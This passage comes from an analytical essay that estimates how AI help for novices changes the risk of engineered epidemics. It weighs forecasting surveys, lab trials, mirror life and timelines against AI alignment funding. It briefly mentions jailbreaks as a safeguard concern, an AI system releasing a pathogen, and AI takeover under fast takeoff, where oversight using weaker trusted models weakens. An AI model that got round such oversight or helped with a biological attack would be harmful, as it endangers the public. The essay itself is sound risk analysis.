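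Taken literally, the survey implies that the risk was already 1.5% a year by the spring of 2025, but there is good reason to doubt that. Later that year, the institute asked a new group of forecasters about 2028, and their median was again 0.3%. The groups differed, and some of the new forecasters may not have heard about o3's score, but their answer is hard to reconcile with the belief that the score alone made an epidemic five times as likely.

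The way the question was posed may be part of the explanation. Experts who expected AI to match the virologists in the 2030s had to imagine it happening by 2026. They may have pictured a world where AI was advancing rapidly in everything, including hands-on laboratory work, and forecast the risk in that world. Their forecasts would then combine the effect of this one capability with the effects of everything else its early arrival would suggest. The later forecasts, which start from the results of a laboratory trial, are a better guide to how AI help for novices affects the risk.

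### Forecasts before and after the laboratory trial

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe the institute's survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, who did not yet know the results of the Hong trial. The forecasters predicted those results and the chance in 2028 of a human-caused outbreak, whether from an accident or an attack, that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage.

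Most forecasters overestimated both the novices and the AI. The median forecaster expected 12% of novices to complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 27% with AI. The actual figures were 7% and 5%. When planning how many participants they needed, Hong and colleagues had assumed 19% and 40%. Superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, though the groups were small enough that the difference between them could be due to chance.

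Sixty-five of the 77 forecasters answered again three months later, after learning the results and seeing one another's predictions. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial's results most accurately, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. The small changes make sense because the trial showed that one route to an attack was harder than expected but provided little evidence about experts or accidents.

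The estimates also became much less spread out. Before the trial, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Parry and colleagues suggest that seeing real results and each other's forecasts built consensus. People may also have moved towards the group's view simply because others held it, which would narrow the range without making anyone more accurate.

The institute then asked what the forecasters would believe if someone repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models. If 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, a fivefold uplift, the median forecast of outbreak risk was 0.7%. The forecast was 1.3% if half succeeded with AI and 0.3% if only 5% did.

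They expected a less dramatic result, with a median forecast for the AI group of 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 one. These forecasts may be too low, since the institute's earlier participants expected AI's progress on the virology test to come years later than it did. But forecasters had just been too optimistic about AI in the laboratory, so their record does not clearly show whether to adjust the forecasts up or down.

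### How much uplift passes through

Dividing the later forecasts by the earlier ones turns them into risk multipliers.

| Forecast | If AI does this | Yearly risk | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parry and colleagues | Raises novice success from 5% to 25% | 0.3% → 0.7% | 2.3 |
| Parry and colleagues | Brings novice success to 50% | 0.3% → 1.3% | 4.3 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Enables half of non-experts to make a virus | 0.3% → 1.25% | 4.2 |
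| Forecasting Research Institute | Matches the top virology team | 0.3% → 1.5% | 5 |
| Righetti | Helps lone attackers with laboratory work and planning | 0.15% → 1.05% | 7 |

Even very strong help for novices raises the forecast risk only four- to fivefold. The published figures are rounded, so the multiplier for 50% success could be from about 3.6 to 5.4.

A simple formula accounts for the two forecasts based on the trial. Let s be the share of outbreak risk that comes from novices, and x the factor by which AI multiplies their chance of success. If AI changes nothing else, the risk multiplier is

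u = 1 + s × (x − 1)

If s is one third, a fivefold uplift multiplies the risk by 2.3, which matches the forecast, and a tenfold uplift multiplies it by 4.0, close to the forecast 4.3. The forecasters answered as though novices caused about a third of the risk, and experts, organised groups and accidents caused the rest. In Righetti's model of lone attackers, people without biology doctorates account for about a quarter of the initial risk.

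The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much AI's measured help would raise the risk. If the Hong trial's pooled ratio of 1.4 held for a whole attack, the risk multiplier would be about 1.13. Even a ratio of 2.62, the top of the trial's 95% range, would give a multiplier of only about 1.5. If the forecasters are right that 11% of novices will succeed with AI in 2030, and the rate without it stays near 7%, the multiplier will be about 1.2.

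AI help for experts could matter more than help for novices. If experts were responsible for the remaining two-thirds of the risk, doubling their chance of success would raise the total by as much as tripling the novices' chance. Some of the remainder comes from accidents, so this comparison overstates the experts' share. No laboratory trial has measured the experts' part of u.

Accidents also make the multiplier for deliberate attacks larger than the one for all outbreaks. Suppose half of the 0.3% baseline is accidental and AI does not affect that half. A rise in the total to 1.3% would then mean the chance of a deliberate outbreak had gone from 0.15% to 1.15%, nearly eight times as high. Forecasters did not give separate figures for accidents and attacks, so nobody knows how large this correction should be. The correction matters for the comparison with AI alignment if the worst catastrophes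 are mostly deliberate.

The formula will also underestimate the risk if AI makes more people want to attack. Righetti tested this by varying his estimates for STEM graduates. When he raised their laboratory success rate to 10%, expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year. When he instead raised the rate of attempts to one per million capable graduates, they stayed below 33,000. When he did both, they exceeded 100,000.

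### How far to trust the numbers

The rate of attempts is probably the weakest part of the calculation. Righetti based one estimate on past plotters who might have pursued an epidemic if they had been able to, and he counted about two science graduates in 30 years. With only two cases, chance alone means the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from an eighth of that estimate to more than three times it. Reclassifying one plotter would change the estimate by half. He also compared such attempts with other rare kinds of violence, which gave a rate about ten times higher, and he chose a value between the two.

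Public records also miss plots that people abandoned or that police kept quiet. For one toxin, Righetti found about eight public incidents in the United States this century, roughly one every three years. Some specialists he spoke to felt strongly that more than ten people a year in the country intend to use it. If they are right, the public record understates how many people intend to use the toxin by a factor of at least 30. The error could be smaller for epidemics, because far fewer people would want to cause one.

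Cybersecurity researchers can check their estimates against decades of recorded attacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that biosecurity has no comparable database and that experts have to reason about attacks that never happened. It recommends including specialists in biological weapons and biodefence on forecasting panels, and training in giving calibrated probabilities. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, an analysis of a forecasting tournament, reports that participants disagreed about the base rates for most questions and about which period of history to take them from.

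Waiting to see whether an outbreak occurs will do little to settle these disagreements. If the true risk is 0.2% a year, there is a 90% chance that the next 50 years will pass without an outbreak of this size. At 0.3% the chance is 86%, and at 1.5% it is 47%. Fifty years without an outbreak would therefore be modest evidence against the 1.5% estimate and almost no help in choosing between the other two.

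The disagreement also means that a donor should use the average of the plausible risks rather than the median, because expected harm depends on the average. The average is higher than the median when a few of the plausible risks are very large. Righetti's 90% range for the baseline runs from 0.02% to 1.4%. If his simulated results form a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, their average is about 0.35%, more than twice his median of 0.15%. Using the average also raises the estimate for the scenario with AI, so the multiplier changes much less than the absolute risk.

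The 0.3% baseline in the institute's 2025 survey was also a forecast for 2028 with no conditions attached, so experts presumably allowed for some AI progress. If they did, dividing by the baseline understates the multiplier relative to a world without AI help. The follow-up is better in this respect because it compares trials in which AI helps with trials in which it doesn't.

The agreement between these estimates is less reassuring than it looks, because they come from overlapping researchers who asked related questions and can therefore share the same mistakes. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) carried out the institute's first survey, and Righetti used its answers to estimate several terms in his model. Williams also co-wrote the follow-up.

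*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) criticised the field's studies as early-stage, often speculative, and limited in methods and transparency. The Hong trial has since addressed part of that criticism by measuring something people had previously guessed. Estimates of how many people would attack and whether an attack would spread are as speculative as before. A multiplier of four or five for strong help to novices is a reasonable working figure, but the data don't rule out two or ten.

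### Safeguards and the open-weight lag

All the multipliers above assume that society does not respond. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked what would happen if governments and AI companies did. In the scenario where AI enables half of non-experts to make a virus, two sets of measures lowered the median expert's forecast from 1.25% to 0.4%. In the first, AI developers would keep their models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. In the second, governments of major economies would make companies that sell synthetic genetic material screen their customers and orders.

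These measures remove nearly nine-tenths of the increase the experts attributed to AI, and cut the risk multiplier from 4.2 to 1.3. If the forecast is right, whether society adopts the safeguards affects the risk more than most plausible differences in how capable the models are. But the experts assumed that the safeguards would work as described. When Righetti wrote in 2025, governments had issued guidance on screening orders but had not made screening compulsory.

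The requirement for proprietary models is harder to meet. Developers of open-weight models publish the models' numerical parameters, so anyone with suitable computers can run and modify a copy. The developers can't monitor how people use those copies or withdraw them later. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that open models are improving rapidly and that people can adapt them in private, outside any regulation. Safeguards on the best proprietary models may therefore only delay the danger until open models catch up.

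The length of that delay matters a lot. Suppose that AI capable of enabling half of all non-experts is available for five years. Without safeguards, the experts' 1.25% a year adds up to a risk of about 6.3%. Safeguards that worked throughout would reduce it to 2%. If an equally capable open model appeared after one year and cancelled the whole benefit from then on, the total would be 5.4%, or 3.7% if it appeared after three years. If transformative AI removed the danger before open models caught up, the safeguards would last as long as they were needed.

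This arithmetic understates the benefit of screening, which works on physical materials and so still helps when attackers have an unrestricted model. The survey summary doesn't report how much of the forecast reduction comes from screening alone, so the size of the remaining benefit is uncertain. Developers of open models can also take some precautions before release, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data.

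Open models' lag behind the leading proprietary ones may protect better against new weapons than against known ones. Axios suggests that the leading proprietary models are much more likely to have the computing power needed to create something novel. An open model a year or two behind them could still teach novices what experts already know.

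## How much of the risk is existential

An epidemic that kills 100,000 people kills about one person in 80,000, which is far from an existential catastrophe. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey thought one AI capability would raise the yearly chance of a large human-caused epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%. There is little reason to expect the extra epidemics to be as likely to be existential as the others, so the existential risk from these epidemics would not necessarily rise fivefold too.

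Suppose, for illustration, that lone attackers and small groups cause two-thirds of these epidemics, and that organisations with the resources of a state weapons programme cause the rest. An epidemic has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being existential if a small attacker starts it, and a 1 in 100 chance if a large organisation does. If AI only helps more small attackers succeed, the risks change as follows:

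| AI adds small attackers | Yearly chance of an epidemic | Chance that it is existential | Yearly existential risk, in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small attackers | 0.2% → 1.4% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.02 → 0.14 |
| Large organisations | 0.1% | 1 in 100 | 10 |

Epidemics become five times as common, but existential risk rises by only about 1%. Now suppose instead that AI adds no attackers and helps the large organisations make worse weapons:

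| AI raises the ceiling of harm | Yearly chance of an epidemic | Chance that it is existential | Yearly existential risk, in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small attackers | 0.2% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.02 |
| Large organisations | 0.1% | 1 in 100 → 1 in 20 | 10 → 50 |

The number of epidemics stays the same, while existential risk rises fivefold. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, worries about both effects, according to Transformer.

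The first result holds only if small attackers are almost unable to cause an existential catastrophe. If their epidemics had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being existential, the extra attackers would raise the total risk from 12 in a million to 24 in a million. Still, the multipliers of two to seven that forecasters gave for epidemics mostly reflect help for novices and lone attackers. A donor who cares about human survival needs the multiplier for whoever could cause the worst outcomes, and nobody has estimated that separately.

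### Where forecasters disagree

The best-known forecasts of the worst outcomes come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, 14 of them specialists in biological risk. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, their median forecasts for genetically engineered pathogens by 2100 were:

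| Outcome | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|
| Kills more than 1% of people within five years | 4% | 10.25% |
| Kills at least 10% of people within five years | 0.8% | 3% |
| Leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.01% | 1% |

The experts' forecasts are two to four times the superforecasters' for the first two outcomes, and a hundred times as high for extinction. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for an engineered pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity gives a rough idea of how likely the group thinks such a pandemic is to go on to kill almost everyone. The result is one in three for the experts and one in 80 for the superforecasters, so most of their disagreement is about whether a pandemic that severe could lead to extinction.

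Neither group debated this question. The organisers feared that written reasoning about extinction would contain dangerous ideas, so they asked about the two worst outcomes only in private surveys before and after the tournament. Between the surveys, the superforecasters lowered their estimate of extinction from engineered pathogens roughly tenfold, while the experts raised theirs slightly.

The experts' 1% is the median of only seven estimates, because half of the 14 biorisk specialists did not complete the final survey. Eight of the 14 were graduate students. The organisers recruited partly through groups that work on existential risk, and they think their experts were probably more worried than typical biosecurity specialists.

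The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile with each other. Their median forecast for the number of biological attacks that kill more than 100,000 people by 2050 was zero, lower than the superforecasters' forecast, yet they thought extinction far more likely than the superforecasters did. They may have expected the danger to come after 2050, or from a source that the questions about attacks did not cover, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen. They may also not have compared their two answers.

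The superforecasters were more consistent. They expected about 0.19 attacks of that size by 2050, or about 0.5 by 2100 at the same rate. Their 0.01% chance of extinction therefore implies that roughly one such attack in 5,000 would end humanity. But superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a few years, and no one has a track record of predicting extinction.

### Extrapolating from small attacks

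Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, tried to estimate the risk without relying entirely on opinion. They start with reasons to doubt that a disease could cause human extinction. It would have to reach remote populations, overcome rare genetic resistance, and defeat every attempt to detect and treat it. No known disease has all these properties, though most of them have appeared in one disease or another. Disease has wiped out a few species, mostly amphibians, and some Native American peoples lost more than 90% of their population after contact with Europeans.

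Their paper gives three estimates. One comes from an informal survey at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks, where the median participant gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100.

Another estimate starts from a government-commissioned study of research on potential pandemic pathogens, which put the yearly chance that an accident in the United States would cause a pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie double this to include deliberate misuse and multiply it by four to cover the rest of the world, which gives 0.016% to 0.8%. They then assume that one such pandemic in 10,000 would be existential, which gives a yearly risk between 1.6 and 80 in 100 million. They call the 1 in 10,000 figure "somewhat arbitrary", and changing it would change the result in proportion.

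The third method extrapolates from small attacks to enormous ones. Deaths from terrorism and war roughly follow a power law, in which the probability of an event falls by the same factor each time the number of deaths rises tenfold. For an attack that kills at least one person:

probability of killing more than x people = x^(−a)

Earlier research on terrorism with chemical and biological weapons put the exponent a at about 0.5, so an attack is about a third as likely to kill more than 100 people as to kill more than ten. The formula gives a probability of 0.000014 that an attack kills more than 5 billion people. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that there is one attack a year and that a tenth of attacks on that scale would lead to extinction, for example through the breakdown of society. This gives a yearly extinction risk of 1.4 in a million.

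The paper repeats the calculation for wars, setting the parameter *a* to 0.41 and assuming a new war every two years. About one war in 10,000 would then kill more than 5 billion people. If biological weapons caused the death toll in a tenth of those wars, and a tenth of these led to extinction, the yearly risk of extinction from biological warfare would be 5 in 10 million.

The extrapolation is very sensitive to the value of a. Raising a from 0.5 to 0.6 would divide the estimate for terrorism by nine, and lowering it to 0.4 would multiply the estimate by nine. The assumed rate of attacks is also too high for the formula. It is based on a list of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, which includes hoaxes and threats, and only one of the incidents killed anybody. Using a rate of one fatal attack in 42 years would cut the estimate to about 3 in 100 million.

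A deeper problem is that the same curve may not fit both poisonings and pandemics. Killing more people with an ordinary attack takes more effort, but a contagious disease spreads by itself, so the true risk could be well above the curve. It could also be well below it, because people change their behaviour when a disease threatens to kill them, and no data point comes near 5 billion deaths.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie regard their two calculations as conservative because historical data can't reflect future technology. That probably explains why Snyder-Beattie's more recent lifetime estimate of 1% to 3% is so much higher than the 2017 calculations, which add up to no more than about 0.03% over a century. Nearly all of the difference comes from judgement about what biotechnology will make possible, with or without AI.

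### The case that the evidence is thin

The philosopher Toby Ord gave the highest of the well-known estimates. In *The Precipice* (2020), he put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the following century at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 10,000 from natural ones. His definition is broader than the tournament's because it includes a permanent collapse of civilisation that leaves survivors.

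Ord's 1 in 30 is an overall judgement rather than a calculation, made after considering laboratory escapes, state weapons programmes, falling costs and the spread of biological skills. In *Exaggerating the risks* (2023), David Thorstad, a philosopher who writes critically about effective altruism, examined each of these considerations and found that none comes close to supporting the number. He accepts most of Ord's facts, including that laboratories leak and that the treaty against biological weapons is weak, but points out that these facts show a risk of pandemics, which nobody disputes. The government-commissioned study that Millett and Snyder-Beattie used ran to about a thousand pages, modelled at most 80 million deaths, and did not mention existential risk.

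Thorstad also interprets the history differently from Ord. Ord presents the 9,000 scientists who worked on Soviet biological weapons at the programme's peak as a sign of danger. Thorstad quotes a weapons expert who concluded that the programme never produced anything that would have changed the outcome of a battle. Ord, like Millett and Snyder-Beattie, also cites Aum Shinrikyo as a group that wanted to destroy humanity. Thorstad says this misreads the aims of the cult, which is the standard example of a well-funded group with that goal.

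His strongest point is that a claim of 1 in 30 needs a detailed account of how it would happen, because most imaginable disasters have a minuscule chance of ending humanity. He complains that he has rarely been given one. Advocates of biosecurity sometimes reply that publishing such an account would be dangerous. That may be true, and it explains why the public evidence is thin, but donors can't give much weight to evidence they can't see.

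Some of the replies to Thorstad are good. Steven Byrnes objected that a Soviet programme using the science of 1985 is little evidence of what a programme could do in 2085, and that no one can have empirical evidence about technology that doesn't exist yet. Thorstad had also written that most experts are deeply sceptical of Ord's estimate, but another reader found that the post supporting this claim relied on two papers with seven authors and a panel of four. A third pointed out that Thorstad had cited the fall in the tournament superforecasters' estimate but not the rise in the biorisk experts' estimate from 0.7% to 1%.

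Peeter Laas, who has a doctorate in gene technology and spent 13 years on an EU country's biological advisory board, sided with Thorstad. He argued that without a large, sophisticated delivery system, an attack would never be more than a regional incident. Jeff Kaufman answered that a contagious pathogen needs only a small initial release. Kaufman is right about contagion, but it does not follow that such a pathogen could kill nearly everyone.

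Ord's figure has little support after these exchanges, but they don't establish that the risk is low. Thorstad shows that the argument for 1 in 30 is weak and offers no estimate of his own. Byrnes' point about future technology is a reason for wide uncertainty, and it applies more to the second half of the century than to the next ten years.

### Mirror life as a concrete candidate

In October 2025 Thorstad complained again, under a post by Ajeya Cotra, that nobody would give him a plausible account of the danger. Snyder-Beattie replied with the example of mirror life, which he would consider an existential risk if the world were unprepared.

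Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses almost entirely one form of each, such as left-handed amino acids in proteins and right-handed sugars in DNA. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has yet made, would use the opposite forms throughout. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium, and the viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might be unable to attack it. It could then infect people, animals and plants, and spread through the environment without much to stop it.

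In December 2024, a group of 38 scientists described this danger in the journal *Science*, alongside a 299-page technical report. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that several of them had hoped to create mirror organisms but changed their minds after studying the risks. They thought the capability was at least a decade away and would require major technical advances and large investment.

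This meets Thorstad's demand for a mechanism better than a general appeal to engineered pandemics does. It also avoids one of the usual reasons for thinking extinction unlikely, since an organism that lives in soil and water could reach people who have isolated themselves. But the mechanism is untested, and a mirror bacterium would find fewer nutrients it could use. British scientific advisers have noted that the bacterium's structure might make it worse at infecting ordinary cells as well as harder to recognise, according to KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news article. AAI (2025), an association of American immunologists, reported a similar criticism from one scientist, Dr Perrin, who thought the warning included too little about the immune system's ability to respond and the many drugs that might work.

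The warning is also narrower than the term "mirror life" suggests. *Moderately skeptical of risks of mirror biology* points out that the technical report concerns bacteria that feed on existing organic matter, and that mirror viruses are very unlikely to be a threat because they couldn't reproduce in our cells. Many researchers want to keep making individual mirror molecules, which can't reproduce and may work as longer-lasting drugs.

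Scientists have moved towards agreement on mirror life since 2024, but governments have made few rules about it. Nearly 100 experts signed a statement at a conference at Asilomar in California in February 2025 that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee went further and recommended a worldwide precautionary moratorium. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, Britain's main research funder added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people could misuse, but a biosecurity expert was disappointed that there was no immediate moratorium. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments from scientists and funders.

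Mirror life became a more prominent subject in 2026. In February the World Health Organization reported in its *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) that scientists had begun early work towards mirror bacteria. In March the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to develop mirror life was growing and that laboratories had already built several basic mirror components, according to Science Focus. In July the research organisation RAND proposed a strategy to stop anyone from creating mirror life, according to KZ24. In November *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported that scientists may now have a way to detect it.

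The timing of mirror life matters more than its severity when choosing between biosecurity and alignment. If mirror life is ten years away without AI help, it adds almost nothing to the yearly hazard h over the next five years, and multiplying that by u still gives almost nothing. The danger would be real only if AI brought the date forward, and a donor would then have to add it as a separate risk. The delay also makes prevention unusually promising, because creating mirror life still requires specialists and large sums of money that funders can refuse to provide.

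### A range for the yearly hazard

Spreading each long-range estimate evenly over its period makes the numbers comparable. One estimate, cited in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, is a 2021 forecast from the prediction platform Metaculus of a 0.17% chance that a biological disaster would kill more than 95% of people by 2100.

| Estimate | Basis | Average yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ord | One person's judgement | 1 in 3,000 |
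| 2008 conference | Informal survey | 1 in 4,600 |
| Tournament experts | Median of seven people | 1 in 7,800 |
| Metaculus | Public forecasting | 1 in 46,000 |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, terrorism | Power law | 1 in 700,000 |
| Tournament superforecasters | Median of 73 people | 1 in 780,000 |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, war | Power law | 1 in 2 million |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, research | Pandemic risk times 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1.25 million to 1 in 60 million |

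A defensible range for h is 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 per year, with 1 in 100,000 as a working figure. The low end is close to the superforecasters' median and the estimate from the power law for terrorism, and the high end is slightly below the tournament experts' average.

The three highest estimates are too high to use directly as h, because they are averages over most of a century and the forecasters presumably expected the danger to grow. If the experts' 1% comes from a yearly risk that rises by 5% a year, the risk in the first year is about 1 in 88,000. Forecasts that take everything into account also include some help from AI, which h is meant to exclude. Cotra's range of 1% to 3% probably includes AI misuse, so multiplying it by u would count AI's help twice.

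Comparing h with the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic gives another check. If in 0.3% of years people cause an epidemic that kills at least 100,000, an h of 1 in a million means that one such epidemic in 3,000 would be existential. At 1 in 100,000 the share is one in 300, and at 1 in 10,000 it is one in 30. Ord's average would require one in nine, which is very hard to believe of weapons anyone could make today.

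Nearly all the width of the range therefore comes from uncertainty about how often an epidemic large enough to count in the surveys would go on to destroy humanity's future. That depends on whether anyone can make something that kills almost everybody, whether a group able to make it would want to, and whether the survivors could rebuild. Laboratory trials with novices can't resolve any of these questions. Natural pandemics add little to the uncertainty. Ord's estimate for them averages 1 in a million per year, the superforecasters' is lower still, and AI help for attackers would not increase either.

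A donor who is unsure which end of the range is right can use the average of the two, weighted by the chance they give each. A 10% chance for the top and a 90% chance for the bottom gives a risk of about 1 in 90,000. Even chances give about 1 in 20,000.

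## How short timelines concentrate the risk and cut it short

The hazard h is a risk per year, so the total risk depends on how many years the danger lasts. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes state risks, which come from remaining in a situation and build up over time, from step risks, which come from moving into a new situation and generally don't depend on how long the move takes. An asteroid strike is a state risk, since one is more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2029. The entry gives AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk. Terrorism with AI help is closer to a state risk, because attackers get another chance each year that they can get expert help and nobody can reliably stop what they make.

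Short timelines raise u and lower W in the product h × u × W. If the hazard without AI is 0.05% a year and ordinary science needs 30 years to remove the danger, the total risk is 1.5%. If AI multiplies the hazard by five but removes the danger after six years, the total is still 1.5%.

| | Yearly risk | Years of danger | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 0.05% | 30 | 1.5% |
| AI help, long window | 0.25% | 10 | 2.5% |
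| AI help, medium window | 0.25% | 6 | 1.5% |
| AI help, short window | 0.25% | 3 | 0.75% |

AI raises the total risk only if the multiplier is larger than the factor by which the window shrinks. With a multiplier of five, about what forecasters expect from strong help to novices, the total risk falls if AI cuts the window to less than a fifth of its former length.

The table uses 0.05% a year for h to keep the arithmetic easy, but that is five times the top of the defensible range. At the working figure of 1 in 100,000 a year, every total is 50 times smaller and the break-even case comes to 0.03%, though the comparison between the rows stays the same.

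### Risk per year and when to spend

Even where the total risk is unchanged, each year of the six-year window carries five times as much risk as a year without AI. A safeguard that cuts the risk by a tenth for one year therefore prevents 0.025 percentage points of risk in the fast world, compared with 0.005 in the slow one. Equipment that lasts 20 years gains much less value, because it covers all of the risk in the fast world but already covers two-thirds of it in the slow one. It is worth only 50% more in the fast world.

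Waiting also does more harm in the fast world. A donor who delays a defence by a year in the slow world leaves a thirtieth of the total risk undefended, about 3%, and could make up for that by investing the money at 5%. In the fast world, the same delay leaves a sixth undefended, more than an ordinary investment return could make up for. So even someone who thinks AI doesn't change the total risk has a good reason to spend sooner.

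### AI soon or AI later

The table compares AI help with no AI help at all. But debates about timelines are usually about whether powerful AI comes soon or later, and later AI would help attackers too. Suppose the six-year window, with its 1.5% risk, opens either now or in 20 years. If it opens in 20 years, the years before it add another 1% at 0.05% a year, for a total of 2.5%. In this comparison, short timelines reduce biological risk however large the multiplier is. They increase it only if society would have used the 20 years to cut the later window's risk by more than two-thirds.

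Trammell and Aschenbrenner work out a general version of this in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). They plot the yearly hazard over time and call the area under the curve, X, the cumulative risk. Humanity's chance of survival is e^(−X). If the hazard depends only on how advanced technology is, faster progress narrows the curve. Society still passes through every dangerous stage but spends less time in each, so X falls. If technology never brings the hazard down towards zero, X is infinite and catastrophe is certain however fast technology advances.

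They also expect a richer society to give up more consumption for safety, so the hazard rises at first and later falls, as pollution can in a growing economy. That may be true over a century, but a window of a few years leaves little time for the hazard to fall.

Their result also requires safety to speed up along with everything else, and they give an example where it doesn't. In it, the hazard is the technology level, which people can accelerate, multiplied by a protection factor that shrinks as 1/(1 + t)² however fast technology grows. If technology grows as the square root of (1 + t), X is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, X is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. Biodefence looks much like this example, because AI may speed up design far more than manufacturing and delivery.

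### Worse before it gets better

Some people think we should build superintelligence quickly because it will end biological risk. *How do AI timelines affect existential risk* explains that delay gives people more time to work on alignment but leaves humanity exposed for longer to dangers such as synthetic biology. Delay tends to lower total risk if the risk from AI is high relative to the other risks.

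By that standard, biological risk is a poor reason to hurry. With h at 1 in 100,000 and a multiplier of five, an extra year of exposure adds 0.005 percentage points of existential risk. If the risk from AI is 10%, a year's delay would offset that increase by lowering the AI risk to 9.995%.

Dickens, in *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better*, gives a different reason to reject the case for hurrying. He considers unreliable safeguards and careless competitors minor problems compared with the effect of faster science. Nobody today knows how to make a pathogen that kills everyone, he says, but humanity will probably learn within a hundred years. If AI produces a century of progress in a decade, a malicious scientist could make one by 2036.

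Without addressing whether attack or defence is easier, Dickens argues that the ability to cause extinction can only rise, because it is roughly zero now. This gives the direction of the change but not its size, and a rise from zero to one in a billion would hardly matter. If he is right that the ability is roughly zero now, a donor should add the new danger as a separate risk, as with mirror life.

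If a century of progress is packed into a decade, the total risk depends on where the risk comes from. Suppose the century would have carried a 1% risk. If all of it came from dangerous experiments that might go wrong, the decade would contain the same experiments and carry the same 1% risk, at ten times the yearly rate. If it came instead from people who might attack in any given year using the science available at the time, they would have a tenth as long at each stage of progress, and the total would be about 0.1%. Acceleration therefore concentrates the risk of research accidents into fewer years, while reducing the total risk of attacks. Dickens claims only that accelerated science is more dangerous per year, and he allows that AI scientists might be safer than human ones for the same amount of research. His essay therefore supports urgency better than it supports a higher estimate of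 total risk.

One reader on the forum LessWrong objected that Dickens assumes AI will speed up biological research but not the systems for managing it. Another gave the example of Claude Mythos, which can find serious security flaws but can also help fix them, so a short head start lets defenders patch their software first. The comparison with software is weak, because one update can reach millions of computers overnight and nothing similar exists for human bodies. A third commenter, who disliked the essay, conceded that defence should mostly win in cybersecurity but that nobody knows whether it wins in biology.

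The same commenter guessed that states with a budget of around $100 million have been able to make a world-ending pathogen for decades, and that none has wanted to. If so, the present hazard depends on intentions, and AI matters mainly because it might give the ability to groups that do want to make one. Carl Shulman's *Envisioning a world immune to global catastrophic biological risks (2020)* notes evidence against this guess: the Soviet programme, by far the largest known, tried to produce deadly pandemic pathogens and failed with the biotechnology of the 1980s. Another reader said part of the essay was untrue but that a detailed explanation would make the FBI jumpy, so donors can't check that claim either.

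The commenter also suspected that people who want to stop AI for other reasons were using biology as a convenient argument. He thought the internet had at least quadrupled the relevant risk by helping people become radicalised, find each other and buy equipment, yet almost nobody would have stopped the internet for that reason. This is a fair challenge to anyone who wants to halt AI on biological grounds alone. It matters much less to a donor, who can't control whether AI progresses and only has to decide what to fund.

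The most useful objection came from a reader who agreed that speeding up all of science speeds up the danger, but argued that developers have options besides accelerating or not, such as directing AI towards monitoring, early warning and defence. The reader thought this would delay the danger by a long time, though probably not indefinitely.

### Takeoff speed

Dickens also claims that AI adds least to biological risk in the scenarios where an AI takeover is most likely. He reasons that a fast takeoff, in which AI goes quickly from helping with research to far exceeding human ability, leaves little time for attackers to use AI or for researchers to solve alignment.

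Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, supports the second half of this claim. Most of the promising methods for preventing takeover use weaker, trusted AI systems to train and watch stronger ones, and they work less well if each generation is much more capable than the last. The made-up takeover risks below illustrate how strongly the two effects combine when h is 1 in 100,000 and the multiplier is five.

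| Takeoff | Window | Biological risk | Takeover risk | Takeover risk ÷ biological risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 year | 0.005% | 40% | 8,000 |
| Moderate | 5 years | 0.025% | 20% | 800 |
| Slow | 15 years | 0.075% | 10% | about 130 |

The ratio differs by a factor of 60 between the fast and slow worlds, mostly because the window is 15 times as long in the slow world and partly because takeover risk is lower there.

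Dickens's claim holds for fast takeoffs that come soon but not for those that come late, because the danger window opens when AI starts to give attackers serious help, which may be long before takeoff begins. If that help arrives in 2027 and a one-year takeoff starts in 2028, the window lasts two years. With a ten-year takeoff starting in 2028, it lasts 11 years. With a one-year takeoff starting in 2040, it lasts 14 years, and the takeover risk could still be high because the takeoff is so sudden.

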